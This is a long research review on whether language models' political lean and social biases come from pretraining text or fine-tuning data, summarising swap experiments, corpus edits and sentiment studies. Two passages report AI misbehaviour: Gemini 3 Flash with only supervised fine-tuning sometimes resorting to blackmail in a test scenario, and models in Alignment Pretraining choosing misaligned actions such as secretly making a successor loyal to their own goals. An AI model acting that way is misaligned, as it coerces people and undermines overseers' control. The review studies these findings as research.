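The experiment most relevant to political lean supports the opposite conclusion. Bhatia and colleagues fine-tuned all the weights of true base models, using two sizes each of Llama 3 and Qwen 3. They trained each model on either WildChat, a set of ChatGPT conversations that also supplied requests for OLMo 3, or Alpaca, a set of instructions and answers written by an older OpenAI model.

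The team tested the models repeatedly during training on 550 questions about 11 topics, such as immigration, abortion and the death penalty. The models wrote five answers to each question, and GPT-4o estimated the probability that each answer supported the topic, opposed it or was neutral. The team measured how much the average probabilities changed and how quickly they approached their highest or lowest point.

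Fine-tuning on WildChat raised the smaller Llama model's probability of a neutral answer on immigration by 0.38. Fine-tuning on Alpaca raised it by only 0.01, but raised the probability of a supportive answer by 0.15. The smaller Qwen model also became largely neutral after WildChat and more supportive after Alpaca. The direction of the shift therefore depended on the dataset and was the same for both companies' base models.

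The smaller Llama's neutrality was close to its peak after 9% of the training on WildChat. It may have reached that level even sooner, because the team saved the model only every 500 steps and 9% is roughly the first save.

The models had picked up the stances in their fine-tuning data. Among the examples related to the test questions, 72.3% in WildChat were neutral and 67% in Alpaca were supportive. Bhatia and colleagues examined 500 of WildChat's neutral examples and found that 62% were more like refusals and only 38% discussed both sides. From these examples, the models had largely learned to decline to answer, as ChatGPT often does.

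Nobody had designed either dataset to teach opinions about immigration. Both exist mainly to teach models to follow instructions.

### Why preference optimisation often changes little

After supervised fine-tuning, Bhatia and colleagues trained the models on UltraFeedback or HH-RLHF. They used PPO, DPO and a third method, SimPO, which trains the model to favor the chosen answer over the rejected one by a set margin. They report that this training caused "minimal to no" change in the models' stances.

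This happens because the chosen and rejected answers in these datasets usually take almost the same stance and differ more in length, tone and style. Suppose both answers to a question about immigration are neutral and the chosen one is clearer. Training makes one neutral answer more probable and the other less probable. The model learns to write more clearly, but nothing pushes its stance in either direction.

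Some of the results are larger than "minimal" suggests, though. The table shows how net support changed during training on UltraFeedback, where net support is the probability of a supportive answer minus the probability of an opposing one.

| Method | Abortion | Immigration | Climate action |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | +0.04 | +0.11 | +0.21 |
| DPO | +0.01 | −0.08 | −0.09 |
| SimPO | +0.11 | +0.19 | +0.30 |

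Under SimPO, the probability of supporting immigration rose by 0.18, slightly more than it had risen in the smaller Llama during supervised fine-tuning on Alpaca. PPO and SimPO also moved the model to the left on all three topics, though DPO did not. Three topics are too few to establish a pattern, but small shifts in the same direction are consistent with a popular public dataset contributing to a shared lean.

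To find out whether the data or the methods limited the change, the team made their own preference data. For each of 9,453 requests, they had a Qwen model write one answer supporting the relevant position and one opposing it. The supportive answer was always marked as chosen in one version of the dataset and always marked as rejected in the other. These are the results on immigration for the smaller Llama after training on WildChat.

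| Method | Rise in support when supportive answers are chosen | Rise in opposition when opposing answers are chosen |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | 0.00 | +0.08 |
| SimPO | +0.15 | +0.02 |
| DPO | +0.53 | +0.46 |

DPO can evidently change a stance a great deal when the chosen and rejected answers contrast clearly. Bhatia and colleagues argue that it works best when the model already leans towards the chosen stance, and otherwise shifts the stance only partially. The immigration figures fit this weakly. The abortion figures don't, since opposition rose by 0.90 when opposing answers were chosen and support rose by 0.84 when supportive answers were chosen.

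The team attributes PPO's small effect to its penalty for moving away from the starting model, and reports that a weaker penalty allowed more change. But the learning rate, which sets the size of each adjustment to the weights, was 20 times higher for DPO than for PPO or SimPO. That could account for a good part of the difference between the methods.

Real preferences could contain a similar contrast if a model's users mostly came from one party. *Political Sorting Can Drive AI Models Apart Through User Feedback* (2026) uses DPO to train separate versions of a model on feedback from two groups of simulated users, one 90% Democrats and the other 90% Republicans. Some of its tests train only on the 500 questions with the largest partisan gaps, the kind of data most likely to change a model's stances.

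### A swap on a commercial model

All the models in these experiments are fairly small, and most are a few years behind the best commercial ones. Google DeepMind has run related tests on the unreleased base versions of its own recent models.

Google DeepMind's *SFT drives Gemini's safety properties* compared the released versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash with versions given only the supervised part of their fine-tuning. The two versions of each model behaved very similarly on tests of refusals, cheating at programming tasks and ethical dilemmas, and on 50,000 real user requests. This agrees with Bhatia and colleagues' finding that the later stages of fine-tuning change little. The researchers did not test political lean, and they warn against assuming that other companies' models work the same way.

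A follow-up, Google DeepMind's *Why do naive SFT filters for safety properties fail*, is closer to a swap. The team fine-tuned the base version of Gemini 3 Flash on 10,000 requests from OLMo 3's data, changing only which models wrote the answers. One set of answers, written by QwQ and DeepSeek models, came with OLMo's data. The others came from Gemini 3.1 Pro and two Chinese models, Kimi K2.5 and GLM 5.1.

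Gemini 3 Flash with only Google's supervised fine-tuning has three odd habits that OLMo 3 lacks. It sometimes doubts that the year is 2026, it sometimes resorts to blackmail in a contrived test scenario, and it expresses distress when a user keeps telling it that it is wrong. The first two depended on the fine-tuning answers, persisting when Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote them and mostly disappearing when they were OLMo's original ones.

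Distress, the third habit, followed a different pattern. It fell when the team used OLMo's requests instead of Google's, regardless of where the answers came from. After training on the same data, it was also lower in OLMo's base model than in Gemini's, which suggests that the base model has an effect too. So different habits in the same model can have different sources.

The team also tried to stop the model from doubting the year by changing its training data. About 7% of the requests had an answer that mentioned a date. Replacing Gemini's answers to these requests with OLMo's removed the doubts, but deleting the requests had almost no effect, apparently because the model picked up the habit from the remaining answers. If political lean works the same way, a company that trains its model on another model's answers would have to replace the political answers with better ones, because deleting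 them wouldn't remove the lean.

### Why the experiments disagree

Itzhak et al. and Christian et al. found that the base model matters more than the fine-tuning data, while Bhatia et al. found that the fine-tuning data quickly sets a model's stances. These results are compatible because the effect of swapping datasets or base models depends on how much they differ. WildChat and Alpaca take very different stances on the test topics, so swapping them has a large effect. Swapping two datasets with the same stances would have almost no effect, however strongly fine-tuning shapes a model. The same is true of swapping two base models trained on nearly identical text.

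It probably also matters whether the fine-tuning data contains examples of the behaviour. WildChat and Alpaca include answers about immigration and similar topics, which a model can imitate directly. Tulu 2 and Flan seem to contain nothing that would teach a model how to respond to an irrelevant 74% in a question about equipment. Without such examples, the model has to rely on what it learned in pretraining. Google DeepMind suggests this as one possible reason why distress depended less on who wrote the answers.

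By this reasoning, fine-tuning should strongly affect how commercial models answer common political questions, because companies train on such questions. The base model should matter more for tasks companies did not anticipate, such as ranking posts for a feed. Nobody has tested this with a swap. Of the three experiments, only Bhatia and colleagues' measured political stances, so it is the best available guide to political lean, but it covered only question answering.

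### What a swap would need to explain the shared lean

A swap explains differences between models, so it is mostly evidence about the provider-specific component of a bias. It does not explain *m*, which contains the shared component and can be large. If we square and add up all four parts of the scores for the 32 biases in Itzhak and colleagues' data, *m* accounts for slightly more than half of the total, the base effect for about 21% and the data effect for about 14%.

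The other experiments have the same gap. Christian and colleagues stress that Llama's reward models rank agency words higher than Gemma's do. But in both families, the ten highest-scoring answers to questions about the best thing included more communion words than agency words on average (3.7 against 2.3 for Llama, 5 against 0 for Gemma). Comparing the families can't explain that shared preference. In Bhatia and colleagues' experiment, OpenAI's models wrote the answers in both datasets, so anything typical of their writing would appear in all the fine-tuned models.

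To find what causes the shared lean, researchers would need a base model or dataset from outside the sources that providers share. Suppose the invented table also included a base model C, trained on politically balanced text, that scored 0.15 with dataset X and 0.05 with dataset Y. C would average 0.10, compared with 0.425 for A and B, so about 0.325 of the lean would depend on something A and B share and C lacks. If C averaged about 0.425 instead, the web text would not be necessary for the lean.

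Using a different corpus is not enough to remove a shared bias if it contains the same opinions. Ceron and colleagues' three pretraining corpora do not overlap, yet they have nearly the same pattern of stances, so exchanging one for another would leave most of the shared lean in *m*. Similarly, a new fine-tuning dataset is not really independent if ChatGPT wrote the answers, or if the people who wrote them followed the usual instructions to be helpful and harmless.

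With both an outside base model and an outside dataset, the main explanations make different predictions. The table gives them in their pure forms.

| Source of the shared lean | Outside base model, usual data | Usual base model, outside data |
|---|---|---|
| Web text alone | No lean | Lean |
| Fine-tuning alone | Lean | No lean |
| Fine-tuning brings out a lean learned from web text | No lean | No lean |
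| Either stage is enough by itself | Lean | Lean |

Real results would presumably fall in between. The "fine-tuning alone" row covers two explanations, since the lean could come from each company's own rules or from materials that the companies share. Researchers could separate these by changing one at a time, for example by keeping the usual rules but having people write all the answers.

For this experiment, fine-tuning a small open model on a new dataset would be fairly cheap, but a base model that hasn't learned from the usual web text would require a new corpus and pretraining from scratch. A cheaper compromise is to continue pretraining an existing base model on different text, although it would still have learned from the usual web text first.

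## Whether changing the pretraining corpus changes the bias

If web text causes the shared lean, a model that learns from different text should lean differently. Researchers have tested this by training existing models further on partisan text, which takes less compute, and by pretraining models from scratch on altered corpora, which is more thorough. The from-scratch experiments have so far measured social stereotypes or attitudes about AI, and none seems to have measured left-right politics.

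### Further training on partisan text

Feng, Park and colleagues (2023), in *From Pretraining Data to Language Models to Downstream Tasks*, continued the pretraining of two models from 2019, OpenAI's GPT-2 and Facebook's RoBERTa, which fills in missing words. For each model they used six text collections of similar size, three of news (left, centre and right) and three from Reddit (left, right and non-political). They first removed text that a classifier flagged as hateful, to avoid creating hateful models.

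They then gave every version the Political Compass test. RoBERTa can't write answers, so they had it fill the gap in "I ___ with this statement" and compared the total probability of words like "agree" with that of words like "disagree". GPT-2 wrote replies, and another model labelled the stance of each.

Training on left- or right-leaning text generally moved the models in the same direction as the text. The largest shift came from left-leaning Reddit posts, which moved RoBERTa from 2.97 (conservative) to −3.03 (liberal) on a social scale from −10 to 10. Most other shifts were small. Feng and colleagues report that RoBERTa moved by an average of 1.60 points on the social scale after training on Reddit and 0.64 after training on news. The Reddit average is puzzling, since the 6-point shift alone should bring an average over three collections to at least 2. Shifts in opposite directions may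 have partly cancelled out in the average.

Training RoBERTa on more text, or for more passes through the text, didn't push it towards the ends of the political scale. Models trained on text from after Donald Trump's inauguration in January 2017 were usually further from the centre than those trained on earlier text.

Feng and colleagues also fine-tuned RoBERTa and four of its partisan versions to detect hate speech and false political claims. On one of the two hate speech tests, all five had an overall accuracy between 88.3% and 88.8%, but they differed more on hate speech against particular groups. The two left-leaning versions scored about 90 on hate speech against Black people, compared with 88.8 and 88.0 for the right-leaning ones. The right-leaning versions did slightly better on hate speech against white people. But the results did not always split by political leaning. On hate speech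 against men, the version trained on right-leaning news did best and the one trained on right-leaning Reddit posts did worst.

When judging false claims, the left- and right-leaning versions of RoBERTa were each stricter with outlets of the opposite leaning. Accuracy fell from 88.8% for the original RoBERTa to 86.0% after training on right-leaning Reddit posts. The effects are small, but they show that the politics of a corpus can affect tasks that don't involve giving a political opinion, and choosing posts for a feed is also a task of this kind.

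Neither model was a chatbot, so the experiment can't show whether these political leanings would remain after chatbot fine-tuning. It also has the usual problems of using the Political Compass test.

### Political text followed by the same fine-tuning

In one of their six studies, Waight and colleagues continued pretraining copies of Meta's Llama 2 13B, each on one of three sets of Chinese documents: news that the Chinese government had scripted, other state-controlled news on similar topics, or general web text. They saved each model after every 6,400 documents, up to 64,000, and gave every saved version the same fine-tuning in English. GPT-4o then compared each saved version's answers to 144 questions about China with those of a Llama 2 that had received only the fine-tuning.

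All three sets made the answers in Chinese more favourable to the Chinese government, and the scripted news had the largest effect. GPT-4o rated the answer of a model trained on just 6,400 scripted documents as more favourable than the original model's almost 80% of the time, where 50% would mean no change. When asked whether China is an autocracy, the original model answered that it is, while the model trained on 64,000 scripted articles answered that China is a democratic country. The effect also appeared in other languages, most strongly in those that share characters with Chinese.

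So a lean from pretraining text can survive fine-tuning, at least fine-tuning that doesn't try to remove it. But the size of the effect is a poor guide to English-language politics. Llama 2's training data had included very little Chinese, so a few thousand documents could supply much of its information about Chinese politics in that language. The data included far more English text about abortion and taxes. Waight and colleagues also point out that the political text came last in training, and later text tends to have more influence. To save computing power, they trained only a small add-on to the weights.

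Text that makes up a small share of a corpus can make up a large share of its documents on one subject. Waight and colleagues found that 1.64% of the Chinese documents in a public web corpus overlapped heavily with scripted or state-selected text. Among documents that mentioned certain political leaders and institutions, as many as 24% did. In languages with little text online, state media can make up a large share of all the text available. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026) reports that it accounts for 17.8% of web data in Uyghur.

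These experiments show that political text in pretraining can change a model's lean, but not that it produced the lean that commercial models share, because every model tested had already learned from ordinary text.

### When stereotypes appear during training

*Tracing LLM Bias across Training* (Yahia, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) takes a different approach, following bias through the whole of training using more than 780 saved copies of models, known as checkpoints. It measures social stereotypes about groups such as women, old people and Italians, so its results are not direct evidence about party politics.

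The researchers' two main tests, CrowS-Pairs and StereoSet, contain pairs of sentences such as "Italy is known for being full of lazy people" and the same sentence with "diligent" in place of "lazy". They calculated the probability a model gives each sentence, adjusted for length. The bias score is the percentage of pairs in which the model gives the stereotyped sentence the higher probability, so 50% nominally means no preference.

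OLMo 2 1B acquired most of its bias in the first 130,000 steps of training, or 6.8% of its pretraining. Those steps still covered about 270 billion tokens, nearly as many as Pythia saw in its entire pretraining. In a separate run with more frequent checkpoints, the CrowS-Pairs score rose from 46.1% before training to 54.0% after 5,000 steps and 55.9% after 10,000, which is about half a percent of pretraining. The model's ability to predict ordinary text improved over the same period, and the score changed little afterward.

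The untrained model's scores also show that 50% isn't a reliable neutral point. The model had random weights and had not yet learned any stereotypes, but it preferred the stereotyped sentence in 57% of the pairs about gender and only 21% of those about religion, presumably because of how the sentences were worded. After 10,000 steps, the gender score had risen by only 3 points, to 60%, while the religion score had risen by 14, to 35%. Judged by distance from 50%, the trained model has a gender bias and the opposite of a religious one, even though training raised its religion score more.

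Fine-tuning did not change the overall scores much. In three pairs of base and fine-tuned models, the average preference for stereotypes about professions rose by 14.1% in OLMo 2 and 9.7% in Qwen 2.5 but fell by 8.9% in Llama 3.2. The preference for stereotypes about race fell slightly in all three.

Yahia and colleagues also looked at where in the model the preference arises. They disrupted the preference by adding random noise to the word that names the group, then restored the original internal activations one point at a time to see how much of the preference returned. The same points mattered before and after fine-tuning. Activations copied from a base model into its fine-tuned version restored the preference about as well as the fine-tuned version's own.

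The researchers go beyond their evidence when they conclude that removing bias requires changes to pretraining. They studied ordinary fine-tuning, which may never have targeted these sentence pairs. Phan and colleagues reduced a different kind of bias considerably with about 1,000 prompts. The tests also measure how probable a sentence is to a model, not what an assistant writes in answer to a question. An assistant could refuse to call Italians lazy and still assign a higher probability to the sentence with "lazy" in it.

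### Word associations in the corpus

Yahia and colleagues suspect that models learn stereotypes because certain words often appear close together in the corpus. To test this, they used pointwise mutual information (PMI), which measures how strongly two words are associated after allowing for how common each one is:

PMI(*u*, *v*) = log₂ [ *c*(*u*, *v*) × *M* / (*c*(*u*) × *c*(*v*)) ].

Here *c*(*u*) and *c*(*v*) are the number of times each word appears, *c*(*u*, *v*) is the number of times *u* appears within 40 words of *v*, and *M* is the number of words in the corpus. The researchers add 1 to each count to avoid taking the logarithm of zero.

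In an invented corpus of 50 million words, "Italy" appears 10,000 times, "lazy" 8,000 times and "diligent" 2,000 times. "Lazy" appears near "Italy" 256 times and "diligent" 32 times. The raw counts make "lazy" look eight times as closely tied to Italy as "diligent", but "lazy" is also four times as common.

- For "lazy", PMI = log₂(256 × 50,000,000 / (10,000 × 8,000)) = log₂ 160 ≈ 7.3.
- For "diligent", PMI = log₂(32 × 50,000,000 / (10,000 × 2,000)) = log₂ 80 ≈ 6.3.

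The difference is 1. Because the logarithm has base 2, the association with "lazy" is twice as strong after adjusting for word frequency.

The researchers calculated this difference for each pair of sentences, using samples of OLMo 2's and Pythia's training data. They then tested whether the models favoured the stereotype more in pairs with larger differences, after adjusting for word frequency and sentence length. They found no correlation before training. A positive correlation appeared by step 2,000 in both models, and in OLMo 2 it remained fairly stable through fine-tuning.

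This is good evidence that the text matters, but other corpora might correlate with the bias just as well, as with Xu and colleagues' court cases.

The explanation may also fit stereotypes better than political stances. Articles for and against closing the border both put "immigration" near "border". To learn which side is more common, a model has to pick up what the sentences claim, most of which simple counts of nearby words would miss.

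### Ten seeds and 25 data recipes

To measure how much a corpus changes bias scores, researchers need to know how much the scores vary by chance. Yahia and colleagues compared ten 410-million-parameter Pythia models that differed only in their random seed. Final CrowS-Pairs scores ranged from 48.8% to 52.8%, with a standard deviation of 1.21 points. On StereoSet, the standard deviation was 0.84 points. Scores for single categories varied much more. Physical appearance scores ranged over 19 points, although that category has only 72 pairs, so the range amounts to a difference of 14 pairs.

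They then compared 25 models from a project called DataDecide. The models all have about a billion weights and were trained on 100 billion tokens with the same settings, but each used a different "recipe" of pretraining data. Some recipes use different public corpora, some leave out one source, and others filter the text for quality. The table gives a selection. DCLM-Baseline is another filtered version of Common Crawl.

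| Pretraining data | CrowS-Pairs (%) | StereoSet (%) |
|---|---|---|
| C4 | 58.20 | 60.68 |
| Dolma 1.7 | 56.17 | 60.97 |
| Dolma 1.7 without Reddit | 56.29 | 60.40 |
| Dolma 1.7 without Flan | 55.28 | 61.40 |
| Falcon's web corpus plus Common Crawl | 56.05 | 61.68 |
| The same, top 10% by a general quality filter | 59.75 | 63.68 |
| DCLM-Baseline | 59.15 | 61.92 |
| DCLM-Baseline, top 10% by an educational-quality filter | 55.40 | 60.30 |
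| DCLM-Baseline, top 3% by the same filter | 52.00 | 59.97 |

All 25 models scored above 50% on both tests. The standard deviation across recipes was 1.77 points on CrowS-Pairs and 1.14 on StereoSet. On CrowS-Pairs, the variance was 3.13 across recipes and 1.46 across seeds, so differences between seeds alone could account for nearly half of the variation between recipes. On StereoSet, they could account for slightly more than half. This comparison is rough because the models in the seed test were smaller and were trained on a different corpus.

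Removing Reddit changed the overall CrowS-Pairs score by 0.12 points. It brought the gender scores closer to 50% on both tests, but moved the race scores in opposite directions. The StereoSet score also didn't change steadily as the share of DCLM-Baseline in a mixture with Dolma increased. At shares of 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 100%, the score was 61.0%, 61.8%, 61.4%, 63.5% and 61.9%.

The strictest educational filter is the main exception. It lowered the CrowS-Pairs score by about 7 points, roughly four times the expected standard deviation of the difference between two seeds. Chance is an unlikely explanation, even allowing for this being the lowest of 25 scores. But the StereoSet score fell by only 2 points, which could be luck. A model trained on only the most educational 3% of a corpus may also be worse at predicting everyday sentences, which could partly explain its lower score.

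### Why the recipes made so little difference

These results may mean that ordinary curation leaves in the content that causes the bias. Most of the recipes draw on the same web, and developers filter it for quality and usefulness rather than to remove stereotypes. If people link old age with stubbornness in news articles, novels and forum posts, leaving out Reddit will hardly weaken the link. The recipes would then resemble the corpora that Ceron and colleagues compared, which share no documents but express much the same opinions.

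Alternatively, the content of the corpus may matter less than supposed. Models could score similarly because of how they learn, or because the wording of the tests favours one sentence in each pair. The untrained model's odd scores show that wording has some effect.

The first reading seems more likely, given the correlation with word associations and the exception for the educational filter. But the recipe comparison can't settle it, because Yahia and colleagues didn't measure how strongly each of the 25 corpora contains the stereotypes. The web-text explanation predicts similar models if the corpora barely differ in their word associations, but similar scores would count against it if the corpora differ a great deal. The recipes are public, so someone could measure these differences without training any new models.

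On the first reading, switching from one web corpus to another or adding a general quality filter shouldn't change a model's political lean much. Changing the lean would require editing the political text in the corpus.

### Removing or adding one subject

In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) made this kind of targeted edit to text about AI. They tested whether models behave worse because the web has many stories about AI systems that deceive people or seize power. They compared four models with 6.9 billion weights, each pretrained on about 550 billion tokens. One learned from ordinary web text. For another, they replaced the documents that mentioned AI, about 9% of the pretraining data, with other text from the corpus. For the remaining two, they added machine-written documents, about 1% of the total. One model's added documents showed AI systems behaving badly,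 and the other's showed them behaving well.

They then described situations to the models and offered two actions, one of them "misaligned", such as secretly making a successor loyal to the model's own goals. The second column gives results for questions that the added documents were based on, and the third for questions with no such documents.

| Pretraining text | Misaligned choices, matching questions | Misaligned choices, other questions |
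|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Stories of badly behaved AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Stories of well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

Editing one subject therefore changed the models' choices on that subject. Adding stories of well-behaved AI had by far the largest effect, while adding stories of badly behaved AI had less effect than removing text about AI. Part of the effect remained after Tice and colleagues gave all four models the same fine-tuning, mostly on OLMo 3's data. In tests that instructed the models to be helpful, harmless and honest, the model trained with added stories of well-behaved AI chose the misaligned action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the one trained on ordinary text.

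However, after fine-tuning, the model trained on extra stories of badly behaved AI was less misaligned than the one trained on ordinary text. Tice and colleagues suggest that a model may need to have seen bad behaviour for later training to target it. If politics worked the same way, a corpus with more right-leaning text wouldn't necessarily produce a more right-leaning chatbot.

Natural text may also have a smaller effect than these results suggest. Tice and colleagues wrote thousands of documents for each of 2,671 test questions, whereas political opinion on the web is scattered and mixed with opposing views. The improvement on the other questions shows that the model learned more than specific answers, but those questions were also about AI safety. The researchers trained only one model of each kind, so their error bars show variation across question wordings, not across training seeds.

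### Models that have never read the web

Some researchers have pretrained models on text that contains no web pages. Feng and colleagues found a hint of how this might affect bias. BERT-family models, which were trained partly on books, were more socially conservative than GPT models, which were trained mostly on web text. However, the two families also differ in design, and later GPT models had been fine-tuned.

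Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) changed the corpus much more in *A Language Model from 1913*. Their TypewriterLM has 7.24 billion weights and learned from 54 billion tokens of English published between 1700 and 1913, nearly all from books in Harvard's library. Fine-tuning it on a chatbot's answers would have reintroduced modern attitudes, so they built the example answers from historical documents, using only words from the source passage and common function words. A language model wrote the requests paired with these answers.

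TypewriterLM therefore comes close to having both an outside base model and outside fine-tuning data, the combination that the swap experiments lacked. But Luo and colleagues tested it on general abilities and history, not politics. A left-right test would also be hard to interpret, because the model's training data doesn't cover Medicare or climate policy, and a conservative answer on women's rights would reflect the opinions of 1900. The model is also weak. It scored 43% on a test of easy science questions, while a modern Qwen base model about half its size scored 77%.

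A more informative test would be to fine-tune TypewriterLM in the usual modern way and ask it about old disputes that continue today, such as the death penalty, trade unions or free trade. If it then leaned as far left as modern chatbots do, web text would not be necessary to produce that lean. Fine-tuning costs little compared with pretraining, so a university group could afford to run this test.

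*Wieszcz-XIX* (2026) describes models trained from scratch on Polish text from before 1918. When the researchers prompted two of them with a period phrase meaning "The Jewish question in Galicia", both continued it like a newspaper column of the time. The smaller model produced a stock antisemitic figure, a Jewish tavern-keeper who spreads drunkenness. The larger one wrote a birth notice when given a neutral opening about news from Warsaw. These are single samples, and the first prompt names the topic, but they are consistent with a base model reproducing the attitudes of its corpus when the prompt elicits them.

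### The missing experiment and its cost

Nobody seems to have published an experiment that pretrains models from scratch on politically rebalanced text and then measures their political lean. Waight and colleagues, who wanted to run a similar experiment with Chinese state media, called training many models on different mixes of text "prohibitively expensive".

Tice and colleagues' design would work for political bias with few changes. Researchers would make four versions of a public web corpus: one unaltered, one balanced between left- and right-leaning text, one tilted as far to the right as the original tilts to the left, and one without political text. They would pretrain models on each version with several seeds, fine-tune them all the same way, and test them before and after fine-tuning. The tests should include free writing and choosing posts for a feed, since questionnaires work poorly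 on base models.

If web text is the source, the left lean should shrink with the balanced corpus and reverse with the right-tilted one. If all four fine-tuned models lean left by about the same amount, fine-tuning alone is enough to produce the lean. If the base models differ but converge after fine-tuning, pretraining affects the lean of base models but not of the chatbots people use.

Removing 8,146 left-leaning documents, only 2.7% of the total, would leave equal numbers of left- and right-leaning documents in Ceron and colleagues' sample of OLMo 2's pretraining data. Tice and colleagues replaced more than three times that share.

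Choosing which documents to remove would be harder. A classifier that labels mildly left-leaning text as neutral would leave that text in the supposedly balanced corpus. Left- and right-leaning documents also tend to cover different topics and come from different kinds of sites, so removing one side's documents would change the subject matter and style as well. Researchers would do better to balance the stances within each topic, for example by matching articles for and against a higher minimum wage, and to check a sample by hand.

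Each of Tice and colleagues' pretraining runs took about 20,000 GPU-hours on Nvidia H100s, which would cost $40,000 at $2 an hour. Training four versions with three seeds each would take 240,000 GPU-hours and cost about $480,000, plus the labelling and fine-tuning. This is a lot for a university group, but less than a fifth of the computing bill for OLMo 3's largest model.

Researchers with a smaller budget could rebalance the political text in midtraining alone, for perhaps a tenth of the cost, since Tice and colleagues found that adding their documents only in the last 10% of base training produced most of the benefit. This would show how easily a developer can change the lean, but not where it came from, because the model would already have been trained on ordinary web text. For even less money, researchers could measure the political lean of the 25 DataDecide models, for instance by comparing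 the probabilities they assign to sentences that differ only in their stance. These models are so small that finding no difference would mean little, but a clear difference between recipes would be worth following up.

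## Whether sentiment and toxicity have the same source as political lean

Chatbots rarely write anything hostile, but all three models that Pagan and colleagues tested picked unusually toxic posts when asked for a feed that would get engagement. A possible explanation for both is that a model learns in pretraining which content is negative or hostile and which content gets attention. Fine-tuning may then keep hostility out of the model's own writing without removing this knowledge, so the model can still use it in tasks such as choosing posts.

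To test whether the three biases have the same source, researchers need to study what a model writes separately from how it judges or selects other people's text. They also need to check whether political lean behaves the same way as sentiment and toxicity.

### Judging politicians in identical sentences

*Analyzing Political Bias in LLMs via Target-Oriented Sentiment Classification* (Elbouanani, Dufraisse and Popescu, 2025) tested how language models judge sentiment towards politicians. The researchers took 450 sentences from European news reports, split equally between positive, neutral and negative mentions of a person, and put each of 1,319 politicians' names into every sentence. Seven models, including GPT-4o mini and models from Meta, Mistral AI and Alibaba, then labelled the sentiment towards the politician in six languages, producing nearly 25 million labels.

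The label shouldn't depend on the name. For each sentence, the researchers calculated the entropy of a model's labels across all the names. The entropy is 0 if every name gets the same label, and about 0.72 bits if the model labels the sentence positive for 80% of names and neutral for 20%. The average entropy was above 0 for every combination of model and language.

In every language, every model on average labelled politicians of the left, centre-left and centre more positively than those of the right and far right. The pattern was stronger in English, French and Spanish than in Russian, Arabic and Chinese, and stronger in larger models. On a scale from −1 (negative) to +1 (positive), Donald Trump scored −0.23, Marine Le Pen −0.28 and Jacinda Ardern +0.12. A few figures like Adolf Hitler, who scored −0.81, can't explain the result. If the eight political groups were equal in size, Hitler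 would lower the far right's average by only about 0.005.

A control replaced each politician's name with a fictional name generated by GPT-4 to match the politician's gender, birth year and country. With these names, most of the political pattern disappeared and the models' labels became slightly more accurate. The remaining pattern seemed to come from the names themselves, since models rated women's names a little higher and Russian and other non-Western names lower.

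This fits the idea that models learn from text how people usually write about someone. If most news sentences about a politician are critical, "negative" is a reasonable statistical guess for an ambiguous sentence, although it is unfair to the politician. Elbouanani and colleagues also suspect the training data, but they didn't compare base models with fine-tuned ones, so fine-tuning could have taught the same associations.

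In a smaller experiment, *BIPOLAR* (Filip, Pavlíček and Sosík, 2025) had five older models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Mistral AI rate the sentiment of mirrored statements, identical except that one named Russia and the other Ukraine. All five models were biased towards Ukraine, giving it higher average scores for both favourable and unfavourable events. But the kinds of event with the largest biases were mostly those on which the models disagreed most, so the models shared a general bias but differed in its details. Since all five companies are Western, their models could have picked up that general bias from similar text or from similar fine-tuning.

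Both experiments measured sentiment towards a particular person, which is close to political lean. Neither tested for a general preference for gloomy posts, which is a different bias.

### "We are" and "They are"

*Generative language models exhibit social identity biases* (Hu, Kyrychenko and colleagues, 2024) tested whether 77 language models share people's tendency to favour their own group and disparage others. The researchers collected 1,000 sentences beginning with "We are" and 1,000 beginning with "They are" from each model, then used a classifier to label every sentence positive, neutral or negative.

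They measured this with odds ratios, where a ratio of 1 means no bias. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it doesn't happen. If 30% of "They are" sentences are positive, an odds ratio of 1.93 means that about 45% of "We are" sentences are.

| Text | Odds of a positive sentence, "We" against "They" | Odds of a negative sentence, "They" against "We" |
|---|---|---|
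| Four web corpora | 1.68 | 1.70 |
| 56 models completing the bare opening | 1.93 | 2.15 |
| GPT-2, BLOOM and BLOOMZ | 1.86 | 1.83 |
| The same models after training on partisan tweets | 4.61 | 6.50 |
| Chatbots in real conversations | 1.80 | 1.57 |
| Users in those conversations | 1.86 | 2.58 |

Most of the 56 models were base models, and most had about as much bias as the web text. Further next-token training on tweets by American Republicans and Democrats sharply increased both biases, especially hostility to "them".

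When Hu and colleagues removed every positive sentence about "us" and every negative one about "them" from those tweets, the smallest GPT-2 ended up about as biased as before the extra training, or less so. Removing only half of these sentences made little difference. So the sentiment that a model attaches to groups depends on the text it learns to predict, and a moderate amount of hostile text is enough to teach it hostility. This is the best evidence that pretraining can be a source of negative sentiment, although the researchers changed only the text used in the extra training.

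The evidence that fine-tuning suppresses this bias is weaker. Fine-tuned models generally had lower odds ratios than base models, but many of them received a different prompt, which included a random sentence from the web to make their answers more varied. In the few models that could handle both prompts, switching prompts changed the bias inconsistently. A comparison of three families of open models, which seems to have avoided this problem, found that instruction tuning reduced hostility to "them" but not favouritism towards "us".

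The real conversations, most of them with fine-tuned chatbots, are harder to explain by suppression. The chatbots were much less hostile to "them" than their users were, but only slightly less hostile than ordinary web text. These figures are rough because "They are" in a chatbot's answer may refer to objects rather than a group of people, and a company advertisement written on request will contain many positive sentences beginning "We are". Still, fine-tuning evidently doesn't remove all of this bias from a model's writing.

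### How toxic chatbots' own writing is

Fine-tuned models write very little toxic text by default. In *HALF* (Mekky, El Herraoui and colleagues, 2025), an evaluation of fairness, models from Anthropic, OpenAI, DeepSeek and Meta averaged toxicity scores of about 0.001 to 0.002 when writing freely. The posts in Pagan and colleagues' pools averaged between 0.08 on Bluesky and 0.19 on Reddit, though the two sets of scores may not be strictly comparable.

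*TriEval* (2026) gives higher scores for four models: 0.050 for Claude Haiku, 0.060 for both Llama 3 8B and Gemma 2 9B, and 0.085 for Mistral 7B. But all four refused every "negative" prompt, and none produced harmful content. The models that discussed a prompt before declining it scored slightly higher than those that refused at once, so the differences between companies in this test come from how their models refuse.

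*How Growing Toxicity Manifests* (2025) notes that Detoxify and Google's Perspective API, the two most common toxicity classifiers, estimate how likely a text is to be toxic, not how severe the toxicity is. So a post that scores 0.9 is not necessarily more severely toxic than one that scores 0.6. *Characterising Toxicity in Generative Large Language Models* (2026) reports that earlier work found biases in Perspective across languages and contexts.

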